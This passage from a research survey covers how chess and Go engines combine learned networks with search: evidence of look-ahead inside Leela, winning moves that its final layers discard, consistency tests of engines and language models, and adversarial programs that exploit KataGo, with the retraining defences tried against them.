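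Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why the same program reached only 2299 against other programs. People usually resign lost games, while programs play on, giving the network more chances to make mistakes. People and programs rarely meet on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

| Engine | Rating | Conditions |
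|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2895 | Blitz against people on Lichess |
| The same network | 2299 | Against programs on Lichess |
| Leela's policy alone | 2099 to 2306 | Against programs on Lichess at three speeds, October 2026 |
| Leela with search | 3444 | Engine rating list, April 2026 |
| Stockfish | 3652 | Engine rating list, April 2026 |

The figures for Leela's policy come from Elias Sandmann and colleagues, who ran it as a program on Lichess for *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes the last two figures from the Computer Chess Rating Lists. Those lists use a different scale from Lichess, so the table can't show how many points search adds.

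Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks because online ratings are much higher than ratings from games played in person. Nobody has tested one at classical time controls, where players have hours to think. The researchers also trained a recent Leela network further by having it play itself without search. It then solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at tactics but lost about 260 Elo points. A network that solves more puzzles isn't necessarily a stronger player, which matters because most studies of how Leela's network works use puzzles.

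### Evidence of later moves inside Leela

Leela's network keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists in 15 successive layers. In each layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, and each weight sets how much one square's list takes from the other's. Because each list belongs to a square, a researcher can examine what the network stores for g6 or h4. Monroe and colleagues kept this arrangement in Leela's newer design and consider it an advantage for interpreting the network.

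In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked inside a network for the later moves of a winning line. In one of their positions, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network receives only the position before the knight move, and the researchers tested whether it represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

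Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with only one winning move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a much smaller network didn't, since simple patterns are less likely to be enough for those. Their first test was activation patching, which puts numbers from one run of a network into another:

1. They changed one detail of the position, such as a pawn, so that Leela's network no longer favoured the winning move. They picked changes that hardly affected the smaller network.
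2. They ran Leela's network on both positions and recorded its numbers at every layer.
3. They ran the original position again, but replaced one square's list at one layer with the list from the changed position.
4. They measured how far the probability of the winning move fell.

They measured the fall in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. When they replaced the list for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) in layer 10, the average fall was 1.88, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. They then excluded the third move's destination, the first move's destination and the changed square. The most influential remaining square produced an average fall of 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

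As McGrath and colleagues described, patching can create combinations of numbers that no real position would produce. That is less of a worry here, because the two positions differ in only one detail and making the same replacement on other squares had much less effect.

In their second test, Jenner and colleagues set chosen attention weights to zero, a method called attention ablation. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination square back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, removing the single weight that connects those two squares lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

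Other heads link squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. The researchers cut the links that would carry information about what a piece could do after the third move, such as which squares a rook would attack from its new position. This lowered the winning move's log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles in this test.

Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move's destination from the network's internal numbers. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random settings. The patching and ablation results show that this information affects which move the network chooses.

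The evidence covers only hard tactical puzzles that the network solved. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17%, where the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than the rest of its head. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares lines as a search program does.

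Cruz (2025) tested longer lines and alternative moves on the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Patching the destination square of the fifth move, counting each player's moves separately, affected the output in most types of puzzle. A probe detected the seventh move's destination with low accuracy, but did better than on a random network. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which the network gave about equal probability to two first moves. Disturbing the square where one line's third move would land often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that it considers both lines.

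A user can set and read a search program's depth, whereas the range of the network's look-ahead varied with the pattern of squares in the line. The effect was strongest when the opponent captured on the square a piece had just reached and the next move went somewhere else. One attention head mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, and another in lines that didn't. Cruz couldn't determine whether this is planning or elaborate pattern matching. Either way, finding look-ahead to the fifth move in one puzzle doesn't guarantee that it will happen in the next.

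### Plans in Sokoban networks

Researchers have found clearer plans in networks for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that carries numbers over from one step to the next. From some of those numbers, they could predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead, and the same numbers also influence those actions. The network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra computing steps, and the researchers showed that training encouraged this behavior.

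In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out part of the algorithm. The network has grids of numbers, with each grid standing for a direction, and a high number at a location means that the network will push a box there in that direction. The plan grows forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, with negative numbers at obstacles. Jenner and colleagues give no such step-by-step account for Leela. Sandmann and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Thomas Bush and colleagues as evidence of planning in Sokoban.

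### Correct moves that the final layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether researchers who know that a network looks ahead can predict its move by working out the winning line. They studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and used a technique called the logit lens to read out a choice of move after every layer. The technique switches off what the later layers add and passes the current layer's numbers to the network's usual output stage. This gives a full policy for each layer, and the researchers had these policies play one another. The first layer's policy was rated 609, the second-to-last layer's 1670 and the complete network's 2268.

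In many puzzles, the network ranked the winning move first at an earlier layer but lower at a later one. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that passed the same difficulty filters and that the network solved. In every forgotten puzzle, the network found the rest of the winning line once the first move was played.

The two totals don't give a failure rate, because the filters removed easy puzzles and puzzles that no layer solved. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 88.6%. The published figures imply that it had found and then discarded the solution in about 450 of its roughly 1,140 failures.

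Of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and 45.6% end in checkmate. In 68.3% of them, the network played a quiet move instead of the winning one.

Look-ahead still worked in these positions. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect on the winning move's probability, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles.

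Look-ahead may not have found every solution that the network later discarded. Sandmann and colleagues tested 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the important weight in layer 12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when they cut the strongest other weight in the same head. The information can take other routes, so 29.9% is a minimum for the share of these puzzles that relied on look-ahead, but simpler patterns may have been enough in some of the rest.

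To find out what displaced the winning moves, the researchers used terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and threats. They calculated how much each layer's policy would change a term on average. For example, if a layer gives 70% probability to a move that raises king safety by 20 units and 30% to one that lowers it by 30, the average change is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5. In the last few layers, the policies shifted towards moves that protect the network's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

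To counter this preference, they calculated a change to the second-to-last layer's numbers that would make the final policy give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied it to every square in every position. The winning move became the network's top choice again in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the setting. Changes in random directions helped much less.

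This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but steering may not be a good fix. On the 10,000 puzzles, steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it did more than restore discarded answers. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a general push towards attacking play will raise the score. The researchers tested steering only on puzzles, and Miłosz and colleagues' puzzle-trained network became much weaker in games. Removing the last layer would be a worse fix, since that layer adds about 600 Elo points overall.

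An auditor who detected look-ahead and predicted the winning move would have been wrong in every forgotten puzzle. Finding an algorithm inside a network shows something the network can compute, but later layers can still change the output. In an engine with a search program, the last step is ordinary code that, barring a bug like Deep Blue's, plays the move with the best score or the most visits in the search.

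### What a one-move search would correct

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. A program that compared the value outputs after just those two moves would nearly always have picked the right one.

But a one-move search has to compare all the legal moves. Suppose the estimated chance of winning is 75% after the correct sacrifice, 20% after the policy's choice and 80% after a third move that actually loses. The search plays the losing move, even though the sacrifice has a higher estimate than the policy's choice. The 97.0% is therefore an upper limit on the share of forgotten puzzles that a one-move search could solve by comparing these estimates.

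Ruoss and colleagues ran a more direct test, apparently with the same Leela network. Its policy solved 88.6% of 10,000 puzzles, while a one-move search with its value output solved 95.9%, reducing failures by nearly two-thirds. The search also raised the network's rating from 2292 to 2418.

At the start of the puzzle, the value output missed the win in the forgotten positions, just as the policy did. Its average estimate was a 21.6% chance of winning and a 36.3% chance of losing. After the correct move, the estimated chance of winning averaged 75.6%. Making the move gives the network a new position and another full pass through its layers, and by then the win is usually much easier to detect.

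When the policy gives the correct move a low probability, the full tree search mostly just takes longer to find it. Sandmann and colleagues measured the delay by running Leela with its normal policy and with the policy from the second-to-last layer. They counted a puzzle as solved if the engine played the correct first move.

| Search limit, in positions | Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles, second-to-last layer | Solved puzzles, second-to-last layer |
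|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

The normal engine needed 32 positions to do about as well on the forgotten puzzles as the altered one did with eight. On the puzzles the network had solved, the normal policy was right almost every time at every search limit, so the last layer helped there. The normal policy starts at 0% on the forgotten puzzles because the researchers chose puzzles it had failed. The table therefore shows how quickly search corrects this kind of error, not how much search improves play in general. Even at 2,048 positions, the engine missed about 80 of the 8,648 solutions.

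Leela's policy most likely avoids these moves because it learned a preference that suits ordinary games and applied it to positions where that preference fails. To check whether a fault in the self-play search used for training had taught the policy to avoid them, Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution.

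### Look-ahead inside an evaluation

Jenner and colleagues found signs that Leela's network looks ahead, although in the usual division of a hybrid engine only the search program does. They found these signs in layers that the policy and value outputs share, so the information is available to both. But they measured its effect only on the policy, so the value output may not use it.

If the value output uses it, a score in Leela's tree may depend on a sacrifice beyond the end of the recorded line, much as an NNUE's score may depend on a fork that the search never reached. Searching further from the end of that line might find a different reason for the same score.

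Learned look-ahead also affects how to interpret experiments that switch off the search program. Leela gains 566 Elo points from 400 passes of tree search, but its network already does some looking ahead without them. The gain therefore measures what the search program adds to that network, not the full value of looking ahead.

When a hybrid engine misses a winning move because its policy network gave the move a low probability, the fault may lie in the network's look-ahead or in the layers that follow it. The search record can't show which, but examining the policy network layer by layer can help identify the source.

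## Which engines contradict themselves most often?

An engine contradicts itself when it gives different scores to two positions that must have the same value. Researchers have found contradictions in both hand-crafted engines and hybrids. How often they occur depends more on how much the engine searches than on whether its evaluation was hand-written or learned.

### How a contradiction proves an error

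People can't check most of the scores an engine gives if it plays better than they do. Endgame tablebases store the correct result for positions with up to seven pieces, so they can be used to check scores in those positions, but not in positions with more pieces. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compares the two engines against these tablebases.

Testers of other software have the same problem. *MetaSpace* (2026) gives the example of a program that calculates sines. Since sin(x) equals sin(π − x), a tester can run the program on both x and π − x and compare the results. If it gives 0.84 for one and 0.80 for the other, the tester knows that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Programmers call this method metamorphic testing.

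The size of a contradiction also sets a minimum for the error. If an engine scores one position at 0.3 and an equivalent one at 0.1, at least one score is off by 0.1 or more, whatever the true value is. But a lack of contradictions doesn't show that an engine is accurate, since an engine that scored every position at zero would never contradict itself.

Chess programmers have long used such tests to find bugs in evaluation functions. Debian's *evtest.c*, a source file from the hand-crafted engine Crafty, contains a test that flips each position in several ways and checks that the score stays exactly the same, apart from the change of colour. In *Position flipping*, a programmer called michiguel describes catching bugs early by running a similar check at every evaluation while debugging. A Stockfish developer in the same discussion had never found a use for it.

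### Four checks for chess engines

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested whole engines, including their search. They used Leela and Stockfish 15.1, which could run with either its classical evaluation or its NNUE. Their four checks rest on the rules of chess:

- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value of the position.
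- Recommended move: the score should stay almost the same after the engine's own choice of best move.
- Mirrored position: if White and Black trade places, including whose turn it is, each side's chances trade places too.
- Rotated board: without pawns or castling, no direction on the board is special, so turning or reflecting the board changes nothing.

The recommended-move check is slightly looser than the others because an engine's evaluation can become a little more certain as fewer moves remain. Fluri and colleagues didn't count such small changes as failures.

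The first three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. The fourth used 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns, along with seven rotations and reflections of each, and recorded the largest difference in score. Scores ran from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Both engines ran on a single thread with repeatable settings, so the contradictions didn't come from variation between runs.

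### More search, fewer contradictions

With 400 nodes per search, Leela's score shifted by more than 0.05 on 20.2% of the rotated boards, 19.5% of recommended moves, 6.3% of forced moves and 0.4% of mirrored positions. Leela's designers probably prevented most contradictions between mirrored positions by always giving the network the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, which makes the two inputs nearly identical.

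Large contradictions were rare but serious. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended moving a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, it gave Black no chance, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

Fluri and colleagues then repeated the recommended-move check with different search limits but the same network, so the results isolate the effect of search. With a limit of one node, Leela is in effect a search-free network.

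| Nodes | Shift above 0.05 | Shift above 0.25 | Shift above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

The first hundred nodes of search removed more than 95% of the shifts above 0.25. Progress was slower after that. Increasing the search from 400 nodes to 3,200 cut the number of shifts above 0.05 to a third, and at that rate, halving the number takes nearly four times as much search.

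Testers can find contradictions more often by looking for them than by sampling positions at random. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which kept the positions with the largest contradictions, changed them slightly and tested them again. When the engine searched 1,600 nodes, random sampling found shifts above 0.5 on 0.05% of rotated boards. Three runs of the genetic algorithm found them on 0.2% to 0.5%, even though it tested only one rotation.

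### Hand-written and learned evaluations in Stockfish

To compare Stockfish's classical and NNUE evaluations at equal strength, Fluri and colleagues adjusted each version's search until it scored about 50% against Leela searching 400 nodes. The NNUE version needed about 81,000 nodes. The paper gives the classical version's budget as 4.1 million nodes in one place and 1.4 million in another, which is about 50 or 17 times as many as the NNUE version used. They then reran the classical version with 81,000 nodes.

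The table shows how often the score shifted by more than 0.05, with shifts above 0.5 in brackets.

| Check | NNUE, 81,000 nodes | Classical, equal strength | Classical, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 25.6% (1.1%) | 17.0% (0.2%) | 23.2% (1.2%) |
| Mirrored position | 25.0% (0.9%) | 16.4% (0.2%) | 25.8% (1.0%) |
| Forced move | 11.1% (0.8%) | 15.6% (0.4%) | 25.0% (1.9%) |
| Rotated board | 7.5% (1.8%) | 3.7% (0.4%) | 25.9% (6.9%) |

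At equal strength, the classical version was more consistent on every check except forced moves, where it had more small shifts but fewer large ones. With equal search, the two versions did about equally well on recommended moves and mirrored positions, but the classical one did much worse on the other two checks.

The two classical columns differ only in the amount of search, and the extra nodes reduced contradictions on all four checks. On three of them, the extra search made more difference than replacing the classical evaluation with the NNUE. On the fourth, forced moves, the NNUE reduced the small shifts by more than the extra search did. Fluri and colleagues call their result only slight evidence that search matters more than the evaluation. The result does not support the idea that a hand-written evaluation is more consistent in itself.

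The classical evaluation's trouble with rotated boards may come from its piece values, which depend on the square and suit boards where pawns advance in a fixed direction. A quarter turn moves a rook from the seventh rank to a file near the edge, which changes the rook's score even though the position is equivalent.

Stockfish's percentages aren't comparable with Leela's. Leela gives a score of 1 or −1 only when it finds a forced checkmate, whereas Stockfish's conversion gives those scores whenever a win or loss is likely enough. This enlarges the differences between Stockfish's scores. The node limits were also tiny for Stockfish, since Stockfish 18 on the fastest hardware searches 81,000 positions in less than a thousandth of a second.

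A contradiction between scores doesn't have to affect the move. An engine that scores a position at 0.6 and its mirror image at 0.7 may still choose the same move in both.

### The order of moves

Stockfish's evaluation should cause few contradictions between mirrored positions. The classical evaluation subtracts Black's terms from White's, so swapping colours only reverses the sign of the score. The neural network evaluation (NNUE) uses two descriptions of the board, one from each player's perspective, and swapping colours swaps these descriptions. The search is therefore the likely source of most contradictions.

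In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated a 2023 study by Manuel Méndez and colleagues that had found many contradictions in Stockfish 15 at a depth of ten single moves, and traced their cause. Stockfish lists legal moves in an order that depends on their squares, so flipping the board changes the order. This can change the score because Stockfish's pruning shortcuts treat early and late moves differently.

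To test this explanation, Martin and colleagues changed the program to list moves in matching order for a position and its mirror image. At depth 10, this eliminated 95.4% of the differences on randomly generated positions and 64.5% on positions from real games. At depth 20, it eliminated only 10% and 5%, although about half of the differences became very small.

Contradictions can also appear and disappear as the search gets deeper. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns at depth 20. In the mirrored position, it gave Black, who now had White's pieces, an advantage of 2.17. The scores had agreed at depth 19 and agreed again from depth 25. Martin and colleagues let the engine search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes, and in every position the contradictions stopped beyond some depth.

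Martin and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is "a feature, not a bug", because making the order symmetrical would slow the engine down without making it play better. Fluri and colleagues treat every contradiction as a failure, because at least one score must be wrong. The two views are compatible, since a program can work as intended and still give a wrong score. Ordinary code caused many of the contradictions, so the researchers could change that code and see the differences disappear, which is useful for an auditor.

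The newest engine in these studies is Stockfish 16, which behaved much like Stockfish 15 but contradicted itself somewhat less often. The results may not apply to Stockfish 18 and later, because their correction history could add or remove contradictions.

### Language models

Large language models can also score chess positions without a search program. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on several checks, each with 500 pairs of positions. A pair counted as consistent if the two scores were within three pawns of each other, after reversing the sign of one score when the colours were swapped.

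| Change to the position | Consistent pairs, worst model | Consistent pairs, best model |
|---|---|---|
| Half turn of a board without pawns | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| Left and right reversed | 27.2% | 76.0% |
| Colours traded | 32.2% | 77.4% |
| Written out in words instead of chess notation | 54.2% | 97.4% |

Many of the failures on rotated boards began with the models misreading the position. The models declined to score 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the originals. Of those refusals, 818 included the false claim that one side had more than one king, when every position had exactly one of each colour. The notation lists the board row by row, normally starting with Black's home row, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the models were relying on this familiar pattern.

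We can therefore infer little from these results about networks such as Leela's, which receive the board directly. They also don't allow a fair comparison with Stockfish, because the researchers kept only pairs that Stockfish scored almost equally. The positions were unusual, and five of the six models answered without working through the problem first.

### Harmless stones in Go

Two Go positions are equivalent if they differ only by a stone that achieves nothing, such as one deep inside territory that already belongs to one side, so the best move should be the same in both. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for cases where adding one or two such stones made a strong program choose a losing move.

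The rules of Go can't prove that a stone is harmless, so the researchers used KataGo with 800 passes of tree search to judge each one. They accepted a stone if it changed KataGo's estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. In one example, two distant stones led KataGo with 50 passes to save four of its own stones instead of capturing a much larger group.

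Researchers tested KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had played against itself. They counted an attack on a game as successful if it worked on at least one position in that game.

| Passes of search | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones | Badly wrong score, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
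| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

As in chess, more search eventually helped, but a little gave no protection. Against single-stone alterations, five passes did worse than one. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions to try, and one success was enough, so the percentages aren't error rates for ordinary play.

Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them. They could recognise every wrong move by a network without search, but only 70% of those by programs with search. Search made the mistakes rarer but harder for people to spot.

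Part of the cause was that the network's input includes the most recent moves. The added stones were the last of these moves, and the network relied too heavily on them. Lan and colleagues averaged the network's normal policy with its policy for the same position after reordering the recent moves. Without any search, this reduced the attack's success rate from 84% to 58% for one stone and from 100% to 89% for two, a better result than 25 passes of search had achieved.

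Lan and colleagues placed the stones themselves and had no way to steer a real game into one of these positions. Other researchers have since trained opponents that lead KataGo into losing positions during normal play.

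## Why did search not protect Go engines from a simple trick?

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a Go program that loses to beginners but beats KataGo in most games, even when KataGo makes ten million passes of tree search before each move. Search can correct a wrong evaluation only if it reaches a position where the error shows, and in these games that position is usually too many moves ahead.

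### The rules that matter

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a board, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

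A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner couldn't have saved them, and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these tests leave most dead stones on the board. An empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stone borders it.

### Training against one fixed engine

KataGo's network learns from games against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Their main target was the strongest network at the time, from June 2022. The adversary could run that network on any position but could not read its weights.

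The adversary uses Monte Carlo tree search, but on KataGo's turns in the tree it takes a move from KataGo's own policy. The search therefore finds moves that work against KataGo, even if a sensible opponent would refute them. The usual form of this method treats KataGo as if it played without search, which takes less computation but is inaccurate.

The adversary's network began with random weights and would have lost nearly every game against a strong opponent, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a later version, and eventually to the June 2022 network with up to 131,072 visits per move.

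The finished adversary isn't a strong player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS. Its wins must therefore come from a particular weakness in KataGo.

### Passing too early

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner, left scattered stones in KataGo's much larger area, and passed as soon as KataGo did. KataGo hadn't captured the scattered stones, so its large area earned no points. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by 135 points on average, but one move later it had lost by 86.

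A small search stops this trick. When the search tries a pass followed by the opponent's pass, it scores the finished game by the rules instead of using the network's estimate. Against KataGo with eight visits, the adversary still won 88% of games if it modelled KataGo's search accurately. With 16 visits it won 8%, and by 32 visits the trick no longer worked.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then blocked the passing trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary. It found what they call the cyclic attack:

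1. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole ring.

In one game, KataGo searched 1,600 visits per move and rated its winning chances above 90% before move 10. The adversary started the inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

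KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, point out that an amateur can defend by capturing the small inner group first.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network may rate a ring of stones as very safe because it counts the same liberties several times. The network passes information from point to point, so information that travels around a ring comes back to where it started.

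### What more search achieved

The table gives results against the June 2022 network without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With the passing rule, the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits was 96%. KataGo's network is the same in every row, so the differences come from its search. Going from 4,096 visits to ten million takes about 2,400 times as much computation and raises KataGo's own score from 3% to 28%. At ten million visits, one move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo already plays better than any human at 128 visits.

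The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the gap between them could be chance. The adversary's mistakes also make search look more protective than it is. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, but it had reached a winning position in five of those nine. In all five, it found the right move once it modelled KataGo's search more accurately.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, also tested search on single positions. From each of ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, Pelrine took the last position from which it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in five of these with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. The researchers then tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. It chose a losing move in all five, even with a billion visits.

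The adversary had learned to set its traps further ahead. Low-search versions of KataGo had their last chance to escape an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. When KataGo searched with ten million visits, the average was 8.4. Even with only three plausible moves in each position, looking two moves further means searching nine times as many lines.

The learned evaluation makes the same error about the ring at every position in a line until the line reaches the capture. The policy probably also leads the search to give few visits to moves that would rescue the ring.

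Timbers and colleagues (2022) found a similar weakness in AlphaZero using a method they developed called approximate best response. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. That opponent's exploitability is the difference between this score and the result when both sides play perfectly. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for Go, but any successful adversary gives a lower bound on it.

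According to Wang and colleagues, the method won 90% of games against a replica of AlphaZero when the replica didn't search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The win rate fell more steeply than it did against KataGo, but the adversaries were trained differently, so this doesn't show that search protects AlphaZero better than KataGo. The replica's strength is also uncertain. Their estimates for 800 visits range from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best human, whereas KataGo at ten million visits is far stronger than any human.

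### A rule that stopped one attack

The passing rule is applied after the search and prevents KataGo from passing unless all its remaining legal moves are inside territory it can't lose. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the first adversary. This fix was possible because passing is one specific move, which ordinary code can forbid without changing the network.

The rule weakened KataGo slightly. The altered version scored about 46% against the original, both with and without search, a loss of roughly 30 Elo points.

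The rule also introduced a new fault. In a position called a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. Both players should avoid playing there, but the rule can force KataGo to do so. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the altered version lost by 25.5. Wang and colleagues discovered the fault when another adversary learned to set up seki positions.

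A rule against rings of stones would be harder to write because completing one is sometimes the best move. KataGo has to evaluate correctly whether the ring is in danger of capture.

### Retraining and a different network

In December 2022, Wu began using hand-picked ring positions to start about 0.08% of KataGo's training games. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, reports that by May 2023 the network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94% of 2,000 games. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the new network, and the adversary started winning again.

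Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later networks and tried two other defences. The table gives the win rate of the best cyclic attack trained against each network.

| Network attacked | Defence | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at the most visits tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) |
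| KataGo, December 2023 | The same, for longer | 65% | 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 75% | 56% (65,536) |
| Altered KataGo, January 2024 | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer, January 2024 | Different kind of network | Not given | 78% (65,536) |

The rising figures from May 2023 to May 2024 don't mean that KataGo got worse, since each adversary had different training.

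Retraining worked well against attacks KataGo had already met. In February 2024, Wu added positions to KataGo's training from the two adversaries that had beaten the December 2023 network. The cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). It learned to build larger rings and beat the May 2024 network. Its training, including the earlier stage, used about 9% as much computing as that of the network it beat.

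The second adversary that Wu drew on used a new trick called the gift attack. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one in return. That capture is illegal because Go forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, so a group of the adversary's stones that should have been dead survives.

Another page on the website, *Positional adversarial training*, follows one such game. KataGo rated its chances of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 344 it made a gift that saved one of its opponent's groups, and at move 366 it made a second gift and lost the lead.

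The gift attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but its win rate dropped sharply above about 1,000 visits. The damage always comes a few moves after the gift, so a moderate search can find it. The cyclic attack is harder to counter with search because the adversary can put more moves between the mistake and the capture.

For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues started from the June 2022 network. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo, using 256 visits per move, soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on, but the next adversary usually found a variation that worked. The variations hardly differ in difficulty for a human player.

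The final network was also tested against a new adversary that had not played the intermediate versions. The adversary used less than 5% as much computing as the defence. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The nine rounds therefore gave some protection when combined with deep search. They also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, where it lost 66% of its games to the June 2022 network at 4,096 visits.

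Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues think a defence might succeed if researchers could produce many different attacks with less computing.

The last experiment tested whether KataGo's weakness came from its type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from nearby points. A vision transformer can pass information directly between distant parts of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. *Vision transformer*, a page on the same website, describes the transformer's games against professionals, of which it won two out of three.

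Without further training, the original adversary beat this network in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. A version trained against this network won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The weakness is therefore not limited to convolutional networks, although a deeper transformer might still avoid it. *ResTNet* (2024), a paper that Tseng and colleagues cite, reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer designs handled ring positions better but still made mistakes.

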